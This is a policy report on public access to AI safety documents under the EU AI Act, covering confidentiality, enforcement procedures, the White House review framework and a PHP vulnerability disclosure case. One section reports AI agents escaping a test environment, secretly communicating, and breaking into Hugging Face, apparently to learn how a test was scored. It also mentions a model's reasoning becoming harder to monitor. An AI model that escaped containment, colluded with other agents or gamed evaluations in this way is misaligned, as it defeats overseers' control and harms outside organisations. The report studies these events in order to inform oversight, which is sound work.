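
The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* lists her questions. She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting, to explain why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the Code, and to say what reasoning it would use to decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act. She also requested a first meeting by 20 March.

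The European Ombudswoman closed her inquiry in October, and her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome on the 8th. Her encouragement does not bind the Commission, and only the EU courts can rule on whether the exemption is lawful. The dispute was also about what companies must record for the authorities, and the figures would still be confidential even if the Commission removed the exemption.

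### Is a Model Report environmental information?

No court has decided whether any part of a Model Report is environmental information, so the answer has to come from the definition of that term and cases about other subjects.

The broadest argument is that the whole Model Report is environmental information, because it is about training and running a large model, which affects the environment through electricity use. A 2017 English case gives this some support. The Court of Appeal held that a review of the communications and data part of Britain's smart meter programme was environmental information because the programme as a whole was likely to affect the environment. But the court did not extend this to every document connected to a programme. It considered whether access would help the public to understand or take part in environmental decisions, and access to a chapter on political manipulation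 would not help with either.

The Court of Justice set a similar limit in *Glawischnig* (2003). An Austrian politician had asked for information about official checks on the labelling of genetically modified food. The Court held that the access directive then in force did not cover this information, and that a minimal connection with the environment is not enough. The current directive defines environmental information more widely, but this limit probably survives. Anyone requesting a Model Report therefore has to address it part by part.

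| Content | Is it environmental information? | What is decided and what is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used to train or run the model, if the report gives it | Almost certainly | The definition includes energy. Applying it to an AI model is inference. |
| Risk that the model helps someone release a chemical, pathogen or radioactive material | Arguable | Information about a hypothetical release can qualify. Whether a model's part in causing one is too remote is undecided. |
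| Risk of cyberattacks | Mostly no | Inference. A scenario about a dam or a sewage works has a better claim than one about a bank. |
| Risk of losing control of the model | Mostly no | Inference. The route to environmental damage is usually too indefinite. |
| Risk of harmful manipulation | No | Inference, but the definition gives an applicant almost nothing to rely on. |
| Safeguards | Depends on the risk they address | The definition in EU law includes measures designed to protect the environment. Applying it to a model's filters is inference. |

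The row on chemical, biological and radioactive releases is the most difficult. The definition partly helps the applicant, because it includes genetically modified organisms, such as an engineered pathogen, and human health where people may be harmed through air, water or soil, as they would be by a cloud of nerve agent. A company would reply that its model contains no nerve agent. People near a chemical plant live beside tanks of chlorine, whereas a model can contribute to a release only if somebody gets useful help from it, obtains the materials and uses them.

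The company could also argue that the definition covers only factors and activities "likely" to affect the environment, so a Model Report that concludes a release is very unlikely falls outside it. This argument should fail, because it would let a company use a reassuring conclusion to keep the reasoning behind it secret. In the lettuce case, the Court of Justice treated residue studies as environmental information partly because they let people verify an official limit, and it did not first ask whether the residues were dangerous. Extending that approach from a fungicide to an AI model is still an inference, and a court could reasonably decide that the chain of human decisions distinguishes the two cases.

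Winning this point might not gain the applicant much, because deliberate misuse is not a foreseeable release under normal conditions of use, so the emissions rule would not override commercial interests. The Commission could also refuse to release dangerous details on public security grounds. The access-to-documents regulation attaches no public-interest test to that exception, but under the Aarhus rules EU institutions must interpret it narrowly for environmental information and take the public interest into account. It is unsettled how much this would weaken the exception.

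### Could a company say it volunteered the report?

The Convention's exception for volunteered information does not cover information an authority could have compelled. A signatory to the Code might still invoke the exception for a Model Report, because signing is voluntary.

The exception does not apply to requests to the AI Office, because the rules for EU institutions omit it. The company could try to rely on it only if a national authority held a copy, or when arguing before the Compliance Committee about what the Convention allows.

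The Convention's exception for voluntarily supplied information probably would not protect a Model Report either. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must draw up, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A company that sends its risk assessment before the Commission demands it is therefore still "capable of being put under" an obligation to supply it, in the Convention's words. This conclusion is an inference from the Convention and the Act, though a fairly safe one.

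The company has two better arguments, both narrow. First, Article 91 has applied only since 2 August 2026, so a company that sent its report in December 2025 could argue that nobody could compel it to do so at the time. But the duty to assess systemic risk already applied, and the Code's six-monthly updates will soon replace most of the early reports. Second, a company might have volunteered passages that the Commission would not need in order to check compliance, such as an account of a rival's unpublished research, though it could not use those passages to protect its own test results.

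## Who may see the AI Office's files since August 2026

The AI Office first used its power to demand information from AI companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after acquiring it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Office had already been receiving information from these developers since 2025 and had held technical discussions with them about their compliance.

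Much of what the public knows about the requests comes from an interview Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but would not name them. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

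In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named two recipients of the Office's requests, OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned incidents that summer in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the article, the Office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen again mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, so these may be the same requests she had described in August.

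Unlike outside readers, the Office can follow up an inadequate document with a formal demand and fine the company if it still does not answer. By early December, neither the full list of recipients nor any company's answers appeared to be public.

### Experts who evaluate models for the Commission

The Commission can also test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it does so, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand every level of access the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. It may also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' actions.

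The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, or has had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, and maintain proper information security. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

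Under the regulation, only the developer may submit objections to an expert's appointment, so a campaigner who knew of an expert's ties to the industry could write to the Commission but could not insist on a reply.

The Commission's experts will probably see more than METR saw at Anthropic, because the Commission can compel access. The public will probably hear less from them, because METR had the right to publish its main conclusions and the regulation gives the experts no comparable right.

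### A developer's access to its own file

Under Article 8, a developer may see the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, which set out the case for a fine. The rule follows from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes the right to see one's own file. A company needs this right because some of the evidence about its conduct may come from customers, rivals or outside testers.

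Suppose the Commission accuses company A of underestimating how much its model helps hackers, and part of the evidence is a test that company B ran. Company A receives every document that the findings mention, with B's business secrets redacted. A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly the whole file without redactions, but they cannot tell A what the redacted passages contain. The Commission must know their names in advance and may require them to read some documents on its premises. An adviser who takes a job with A or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation must inform the Commission.

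If the advisers think A cannot defend itself without a redacted passage, they have a week to ask for a version that A may see. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance to A's defence. The Commission's internal papers and those of its scientific panel also remain closed.

This resembles the American reading rooms for chemical accident data, except that anyone with identification can use those rooms, while only the defence may see these documents. A also cannot pass the documents to a newspaper, because it may use them only in the Commission's proceedings and related court cases.

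Under Article 9, the Commission may require whoever supplied a document to justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of redacted information. If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim or find that an overriding interest requires disclosure. The supplier then has a week to object before the Commission makes a final decision.

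Article 9's rules for non-confidential versions are much stricter than the Code of Practice's rules for public summaries. They are closer to the EU's rules for pesticide studies, but those studies are published online, while a non-confidential version under Article 9 goes to the accused developer. Article 9 applies only once the Commission has opened proceedings, and a request for information does not open them, so nobody has to prepare a non-confidential version of a Model Report that a company submits routinely.

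If such a version existed, a journalist could ask for it under the access-to-documents regulation. The Commission could hardly refuse on the grounds that it contained trade secrets, although it could still argue that disclosure would harm the investigation.

### Who can complain about a model

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, the right to lodge a complaint against the model's developer. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant's views before deciding to close the proceedings without a fine. The complainant has no right to see the file, so it may have to comment without knowing what the developer said in its defence.

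Members of the public have a separate right to complain under Article 85, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The AI Office's complaint tool does not cover models.

| Person | What the 2026 regulation lets them see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed by the Commission | Whatever the evaluation requires, possibly including the weights | Test the model and report to the Commission |
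| Developer facing a fine | The documents cited against it, with redactions | Reply in up to 50 pages, with at least 21 days to do so |
| That developer's named outside advisers | Nearly the whole file | Use it for the defence without revealing others' secrets |
| Downstream provider that complained | Nothing | Comment before the Commission closes the case |
| Anyone else | Nothing | Write to the Office, with no right to a hearing |

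Suffering harm does not change a person's place in this table. If a model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could lodge a complaint under Article 89(2) only if it also built AI systems on a general-purpose model.

### What the public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face

The same limit applies to Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. When the platform announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already told the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

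On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's platform (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026) specify in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more secret one that OpenAI had not released. Two OpenAI employees gave a longer account at a security conference in August.

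DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, objected that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. On 26 August, METR published a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

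*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary on the conference talk, describes the agents' aim as getting the solutions to a test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference affects what a developer should fix, since better protection for the answers would not stop agents from looking for the scoring method.

The public has learned much less from OpenAI's report to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) confirm in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events to both the Office and the public. Such reports may also go to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. No public copy of OpenAI's report was known by early December.

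Sources disagree on whether the companies informed the Commission before they went public. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to 高. An unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports a Commission official as saying that both companies informed the Commission first. The article is a weak source. A dated copy of OpenAI's report would settle the order of events.

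Journalists have found out whether reports exist on some other incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, but would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the Act requires companies to report "without undue delay" (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). In September the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

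It is also unclear when the law requires a report. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes uncertainty over how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, but Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI did have to report it.

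DIGITAL SME makes a good argument for the duty by pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. That argument would not apply if only an unreleased model were involved. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, in which case the AI Office might have no report for anyone to request.

### The White House's framework for reviewing models

The United States government has withheld both company information and the rules of its review programme. The White House says that on 1 August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. Three days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the text, although several technology companies had just visited Washington to go through it.

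Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none "to hide how the program works" (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026)). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked for the framework's release (Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026)).

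Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It asked for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked the court to order faster processing (Protect Democracy, *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Two weeks later it narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government.

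The cyber office replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the contents of the accompanying index.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
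| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The commercial claim has some merit, because the government says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. It is less plausible that no sentence of the framework could safely be released, because companies need to know what the programme involves before they decide whether to take part, and the equivalent European rules, including the Code of Practice and the 2026 regulation, are public.

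The index does, however, show the public that the framework is seven pages long, that the government has told companies who may have early access, and which ground the government claims for withholding each record. An EU institution could avoid explaining each record separately by relying on a general presumption of confidentiality. Protect Democracy can now ask the court to test each of the government's claims. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November, and none had come to light by early December.

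## Whether trade secrets and security hazards justify excluding the public

The White House withheld its AI records partly to protect commercial information and partly for national security. Both reasons apply to some passages of a Model Report. To justify withholding the whole document, a company or the Commission would also have to argue that publication would make developers less frank with the regulator, or that the public has little to contribute to a technical judgement.

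### Copying by rivals

Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the evidence missing from METR's report, saying that disclosure could help rivals. Gauci, who generally criticises secrecy under the AI Act, accepts that publication can let competitors reverse-engineer a product and writes that such concerns "should not be dismissed lightly". He wants regulators to see more information in confidence, which is different from publishing it.

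Confidentiality can protect the public as well as the company. If a Model Report explained how to train a dangerous model at half the usual cost, a rival with weaker safeguards could build one sooner, which would make the public less safe.

Trade secrecy covers only what a rival could use. That clearly includes an architecture or a training method, but mostly excludes a company's reasons for considering a model safe enough to launch. Safety techniques are an awkward case, because the public benefits when a rival copies a better filter for questions about nerve agents, while the company that paid for the research loses its lead. If companies could never keep such techniques to themselves, they might invest less in them. Companies therefore have a fair reason to keep a filter's details secret, but little reason to withhold how often it fails.

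### Attackers and the PHP flaws of October 2026

A Model Report may describe the attacks that got past a model's safeguards, and publishing those details could help attackers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for more disclosure but concede that security concerns may justify withholding some methods and results from the public. They propose that companies give detailed results to approved government bodies and meet a minimum standard for public disclosure.

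Software security offers evidence on how dangerous such information is. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and wait for a fix before publishing. In October 2026 that arrangement broke down for PHP, the programming language used by some 70% of websites. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. The security team knew of no practical way to exploit it. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the team could not agree on one. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure". On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security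 firm Calif reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further methods of attack two weeks later.

Secrecy had kept the problem from attackers for about two years, but it also kept outsiders from pressing the team to decide. The secrecy would probably not have lasted much longer, because separate organisations were finding the same problem within days of each other.

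The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 22 October. On the 20th, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, which helped others develop their own versions. The foundation says that Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it on the 21st, a day early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. The maintainers moved their own release forward to the 21st.

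Some attackers tried to use the flaws before the leak. Amazon saw attempts from 17 October, according to Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026). CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on the security company's own network, counted 1,187 internet addresses that had tried to use the flaws by the evening of 25 October, including 17 that CrowdSec had blocked before the official records of the flaws appeared. New addresses then held steady at about 130 a day. CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 26 October, and no public attack method worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation.

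Later reports describe real but small-scale damage. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks and that another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls. The attackers broke into most of the firewalls on 23 and 24 October, after PHP had released its fix, and focused particularly on two that seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) adds that attackers reached password data at a European government body.

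Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that no site running WordPress, the popular website software, had been compromised. On the same day Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that PHP's maintainers had fixed seven more critical problems, including an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that one further flaw had become public two days after the October release, with a fix due only in the November updates. By 3 December no reports of mass exploitation had emerged, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had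 overreacted.

This case supports only limited conclusions. The leak may have done little harm because the flaws were hard to exploit. Experts told Greig that most of the published demonstrations worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Administrators had also taken hundreds of websites offline, and a simpler flaw with a slower response could have led to much more harm. However, Dream thought the firewall attackers had built their tool independently, so preventing the leak might not have stopped them.

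The episode supports treating a working attack differently in Model Reports from the fact that a weakness exists. The maintainers themselves announced the flaws as soon as there was a fix, because people who run servers had to know. A company could similarly publish that some prompts defeat its safeguards in 3% of attempts without publishing the prompts. But revealing even that a weakness exists can be risky if done too early, since a few reference numbers and a video were enough to start people searching. If the company can repair the weakness within weeks, it has a good reason to wait.

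A company that runs a model on its own servers can update the safeguards for all its users at once, which PHP's maintainers could not do. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get the patch. Models whose weights anyone can download are more like PHP, or worse, because nobody can recall the copies. Some weaknesses of AI models also have no known fix, so waiting for one before disclosing them would mean permanent secrecy. The company would then have to show that the public gains less from knowing about the weakness than attackers do.

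### Frankness with the regulator

The AI Act's preamble defends confidentiality as a way to help authorities cooperate, and a similar argument applies to companies. If an engineer expects journalists to read her report, she may leave out her doubts, and the AI Office will know less than if the report were confidential. The Office can demand documents and fine companies, but it can't easily punish someone for not recording a doubt.

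Anthropic's August risk report gives this argument some support, because the company was more open in the private version than in the public one about how much AI was speeding up its research.

There is reason to worry about secrecy, and confidentiality does not by itself make companies candid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, points to energy companies, which had unique knowledge of climate impacts and did not fully share it with policymakers or the public.

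Most of the damage to frankness would come from publishing everything. If the Office still received a complete confidential report, engineers could record their doubts there. They would probably write the publishable parts more carefully and sometimes soften them. The Office could limit this softening with a rule that the public version may leave out evidence but may not give a more reassuring conclusion than the confidential one. It could check compliance by comparing the two versions.

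### What outsiders can contribute

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms. That is plausible, but noticing a harm after release is different from finding a mistake in a forecast. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can report it without being able to tell whether the developer's tests were any good.

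There is better evidence that outside experts find mistakes. METR spotted the weak staff survey in Anthropic's February report. The 2024 audit of PHP led to the first clue about PHP2Shell, and outside researchers later demonstrated the danger the security team had only theorised about. But all these outsiders had private access or reported in confidence, so their success supports independent review more directly than it supports publication. Publication adds reviewers whom neither the company nor the regulator would have thought to invite, such as a microbiologist who notices that a test of laboratory skills leaves out the hardest step.

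Such readers may be rare, and finding their comments takes work. The PHP Foundation says that between 1 July and mid-October its security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation links the large number of reports to AI-assisted research. Comments on a famous company's Model Report would probably be no better on average, and the AI Office's safety unit is small, so the Office would have to be free to group similar comments and ignore hopeless ones. This work is manageable, and publishing a document does not create it unless someone also has a duty to read comments.

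### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The claim that lay readers add little also assumes that the judgements in a Model Report are technical. Martino Lena gives two counterexamples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if willing. This risks overstating the danger in order to avoid missing it. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends).

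Both decisions may be right. Better measurement could show how much harder monitoring has become, but not whether the loss is acceptable. A reader without a technical background would need help to understand what OpenAI gave up, but her opinion about the risk would then deserve a hearing as much as an engineer's.

She also has a stake in the answer. Bommasani and colleagues note that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing seat belts, but people cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. Under the Code of Practice, the company decides how much of this societal risk is acceptable.

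The AI Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so companies choose it, and voters who cannot see the companies' reasons can hardly ask their representatives whether the companies have chosen well. This weakens the objection that people already have a say through elections and that those who write comments represent only themselves.

Publishing the reports also lets people check the regulator. The AI Office might accept a weak argument because it is short of staff or wants to stay on good terms with the companies. The European Ombudsman and the courts can inspect files in confidence, but they usually act after a complaint, and somebody must notice a problem before complaining. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure to a carefully chosen group, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, may be enough for some purposes. Checking a test result may be one of them, but giving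 a report only to the Office cannot be enough for checking the Office's own work.

### The test applied part by part

No court or authority has yet applied the public-interest test to a Model Report, so the results in the last column are this report's own analysis and do not predict a ruling. They also differ from what the journalist in Lisbon could expect today, because the access-to-documents regulation does not apply the test to public security.

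| Part of the report | Harm from disclosure | Public interest in disclosure | Likely result (own analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | Low. A few sentences may reveal business plans or details of an attack. | Very high. They explain which risks the company accepted on other people's behalf. | Publish, with small cuts |
| Risk estimates | Low to moderate. A detailed scenario could show an attacker the most promising route. | High. Readers could compare companies and follow changes over time. | Publish the estimates and redact details of scenarios |
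| Evaluation scores | Low for overall scores, higher for scores on single steps of an attack. | High, especially for scores with and without safeguards. | Publish overall scores and redact the most sensitive steps |
| Test items and samples | High. Answers may contain dangerous instructions, and developers could train models on published questions. | Moderate. Outsiders need examples to judge how hard a test was. | Withhold, except for harmless examples and questions no longer in use |
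| Safeguards | Moderate. The exact rules of a filter would help people evade it. | High. Companies and hospitals that use the model need to know what protects them and how often it fails. | Redact |
| Security measures | High. Details would help a thief. | Moderate. The public would suffer from a theft, but does not need a plan of the defences. | Withhold the details and publish the general level of protection |
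| Architecture | High. Rivals could copy it, and an efficient design could spread dangerous abilities. | Usually low, unless the design itself creates a risk. | Withhold |
| Future plans | High. Rivals could adjust their own launches. | Moderate. People may need time to prepare for a new danger. | Withhold products and dates, but publish a warning of any new risk level |

The public interest could still justify disclosing a particular passage of a report. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning impossible to read, for instance, the public would have a strong interest in knowing about that feature, and the company could disclose it without revealing the full design.

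The row on scores depends partly on an argument by Bowen and colleagues, who want companies to test models both with and without their safeguards. In an invented example, model A answers 70% of a set of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards off and 2% with them on, while model B answers 5% and 4%. Someone who saw only the scores with safeguards on would think A was safer, but a thief who stole both models and removed their safeguards would find A far more useful. The score with safeguards on can also make a model look safer than it is, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

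Publishing A's 70% would slightly help thieves choose which model to steal, and a company might object on that ground. But thieves can already guess that the strongest models are the most useful, while the people who depend on A's safeguards have no comparable way to learn how much those safeguards matter.

Very brief disclosure may be nearly worthless. Bowen and colleagues cite Meta's statement that it had found no "meaningful uplift" to malicious users from Llama 3.1. The statement did not reveal whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, companies report whether a model passed a stated threshold. Reporting this is better than giving a vague assurance, but it hides how close the model came to the threshold. Anthropic's public statement that its research was not yet twice as fast had the same weakness.

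The security row restricts disclosure less than it may seem to. Bommasani and colleagues list practices that protect a model's weights, including access controls and checks for dishonest staff. They say outsiders often cannot tell whether leading developers use these practices. A company could confirm that it uses access controls and staff checks, and that an outside specialist has tested them. A thief would learn very little from this, since he would expect some controls anyway.

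### Partial access and public versions

The most direct way to make these results public is for each company to file a non-confidential version along with the full Model Report. Companies that apply to EFSA already do this for food-safety studies, and they must justify each item they remove. Anyone requesting the report would then not have to wait months while officials and the company argue about redactions. Companies that already publish long system cards would have little extra to write, but the AI Office would have the added work of checking whether the redactions were justified.

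Explained redactions would help even if the Office checked only some of them. A note such as "Two pages on the rules of the biological filter, removed because they would help people evade it" gives a critic something to challenge, which a blank space or a smoothly edited summary doesn't. California's SB 53 already requires explanations of this kind. In a few cases the explanation would itself reveal the secret, so it could name only a general category. METR encountered this problem at Anthropic.

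The Office could also write the public summary itself. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report on each medicine it recommends, after removing commercially confidential information. In an equivalent report on an AI model, the Office could put different companies' risk ratings on a common scale and explain where officials disagreed with the developer. But writing this report would take longer, and the Office can't be expected to point out what its own staff have missed. Its summary would therefore be useful alongside the company's public version, but wouldn't replace it well.

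Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers a model for giving selected people more information than the public gets. It lets vetted researchers study unpublished data from the largest online platforms to understand the risks those platforms pose. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must then propose another way to provide access.

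The article does not cover Model Reports, so lawmakers would have to write an equivalent for them, ideally before a dispute as urgent as the one over H5N1. The equivalent would improve on METR's arrangement with Anthropic in one important way, because a regulator would decide who gets access. Its main gap is that it excludes people such as investigative journalists and independent engineers.

The PHP leak shows the risk of sharing too much. Calif revealed its attack by accident, and, by the foundation's account, a trusted distributor broke the agreed embargo. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Vetted researchers could read a company's reasoning and complete test results while the company withheld attacks that still worked against its current safeguards.

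Gauci proposes secure facilities, funded by an industry levy, where experts could examine confidential algorithms for a regulator. He bases the proposal on the supervision of automated trading in financial markets. Vetted researchers could use the same facilities. As with the American reading rooms, visiting would be less convenient than downloading a document, but researchers with funding and a specific question are more likely to make the trip than residents who are generally concerned.

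A public register of safety decisions would disclose much less and might be easier to agree on. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office list the points in a model's development where companies have to make value judgements, and that each company state what it chose and on what principle. One entry might cover how the company counts refusals in tests of dangerous abilities. The Office could then see which companies consistently differed from the others and ask them why. She argues that officials could draw up a first version from documents that are already public.

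Most entries in such a register would contain no trade secrets and nothing that would help an attacker, so there would be little reason to keep them from the public. However, companies might fill the register with stock phrases. It would also record their decisions without the evidence, so readers could object to a decision but could not check the facts behind it. The register would work best alongside the public version of the Model Report.

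Citizens' panels draw on a wider range of people than those who respond to consultations. Organisers choose members at random, often adjusting the selection to reflect the population, and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. The Commission held one on virtual worlds in 2023. A panel could consider how much loss of monitoring is tolerable in exchange for a more capable model, a question poorly suited to an ordinary comment form.

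A panel would provide the intensive communication that worked best in the environmental cases that Jager, Newig and colleagues studied. But panels are too slow and expensive to convene for every model, and whoever picks the experts and writes the questions can influence the answer. A panel would also have real power only if the Office or the companies had to respond to its recommendations, and at present nobody has to.

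### When the public could comment

An AI company could in principle finish its model, publish the non-confidential report and wait for comments before launch. Outsiders couldn't yet use the model, so publishing a weakness would be less dangerous than after release. The company could still add safeguards, limit access or delay the launch. It would be unlikely to abandon a model it had just paid to train, but a developer that has already bought the land for a chemical plant is similarly unlikely to abandon the project.

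But thirty days, the minimum for an environmental impact report, is a long time in this industry. If a model stayed among the most capable for six months, the wait would take up a sixth of that time, and answering the comments would add to the delay. Rivals outside the EU would see the report and could launch first. Delay would also hold back useful work, since AI tools helped find the PHP flaws. A wait before public release would not protect anyone from what the model did inside the company in the meantime.

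Waiting for comments on every model would therefore be hard to justify. Many updates change little, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe a major new model as a small revision.

Consulting the public on Frameworks avoids most of the delay. A company can revise its Framework while training continues, so people could say which risks they would accept before the company had a finished model to sell. The Aarhus Convention calls for participation while all options are open, and more of them are open at this stage. A Framework also contains fewer secrets than a Model Report.

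But outsiders who comment on a Framework can't catch a bad test that the company designs a year later. To do that, they need the public version of the individual Model Report. They could comment on it after launch, and the company could respond in its next regular update to the AI Office. Late comments are less useful than early ones, but they are still useful for AI models because a company can change the safeguards of a model it hosts far more easily than a developer can move a finished power station.

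A short consultation before launch makes the most sense when a model is about to enter a higher risk tier than any of the company's earlier models. The Code of Practice already requires each Framework to estimate when this will happen, so the company could schedule the consultation in advance. But the company could avoid it by raising the tier's threshold shortly before launch, unless that change also required a consultation.
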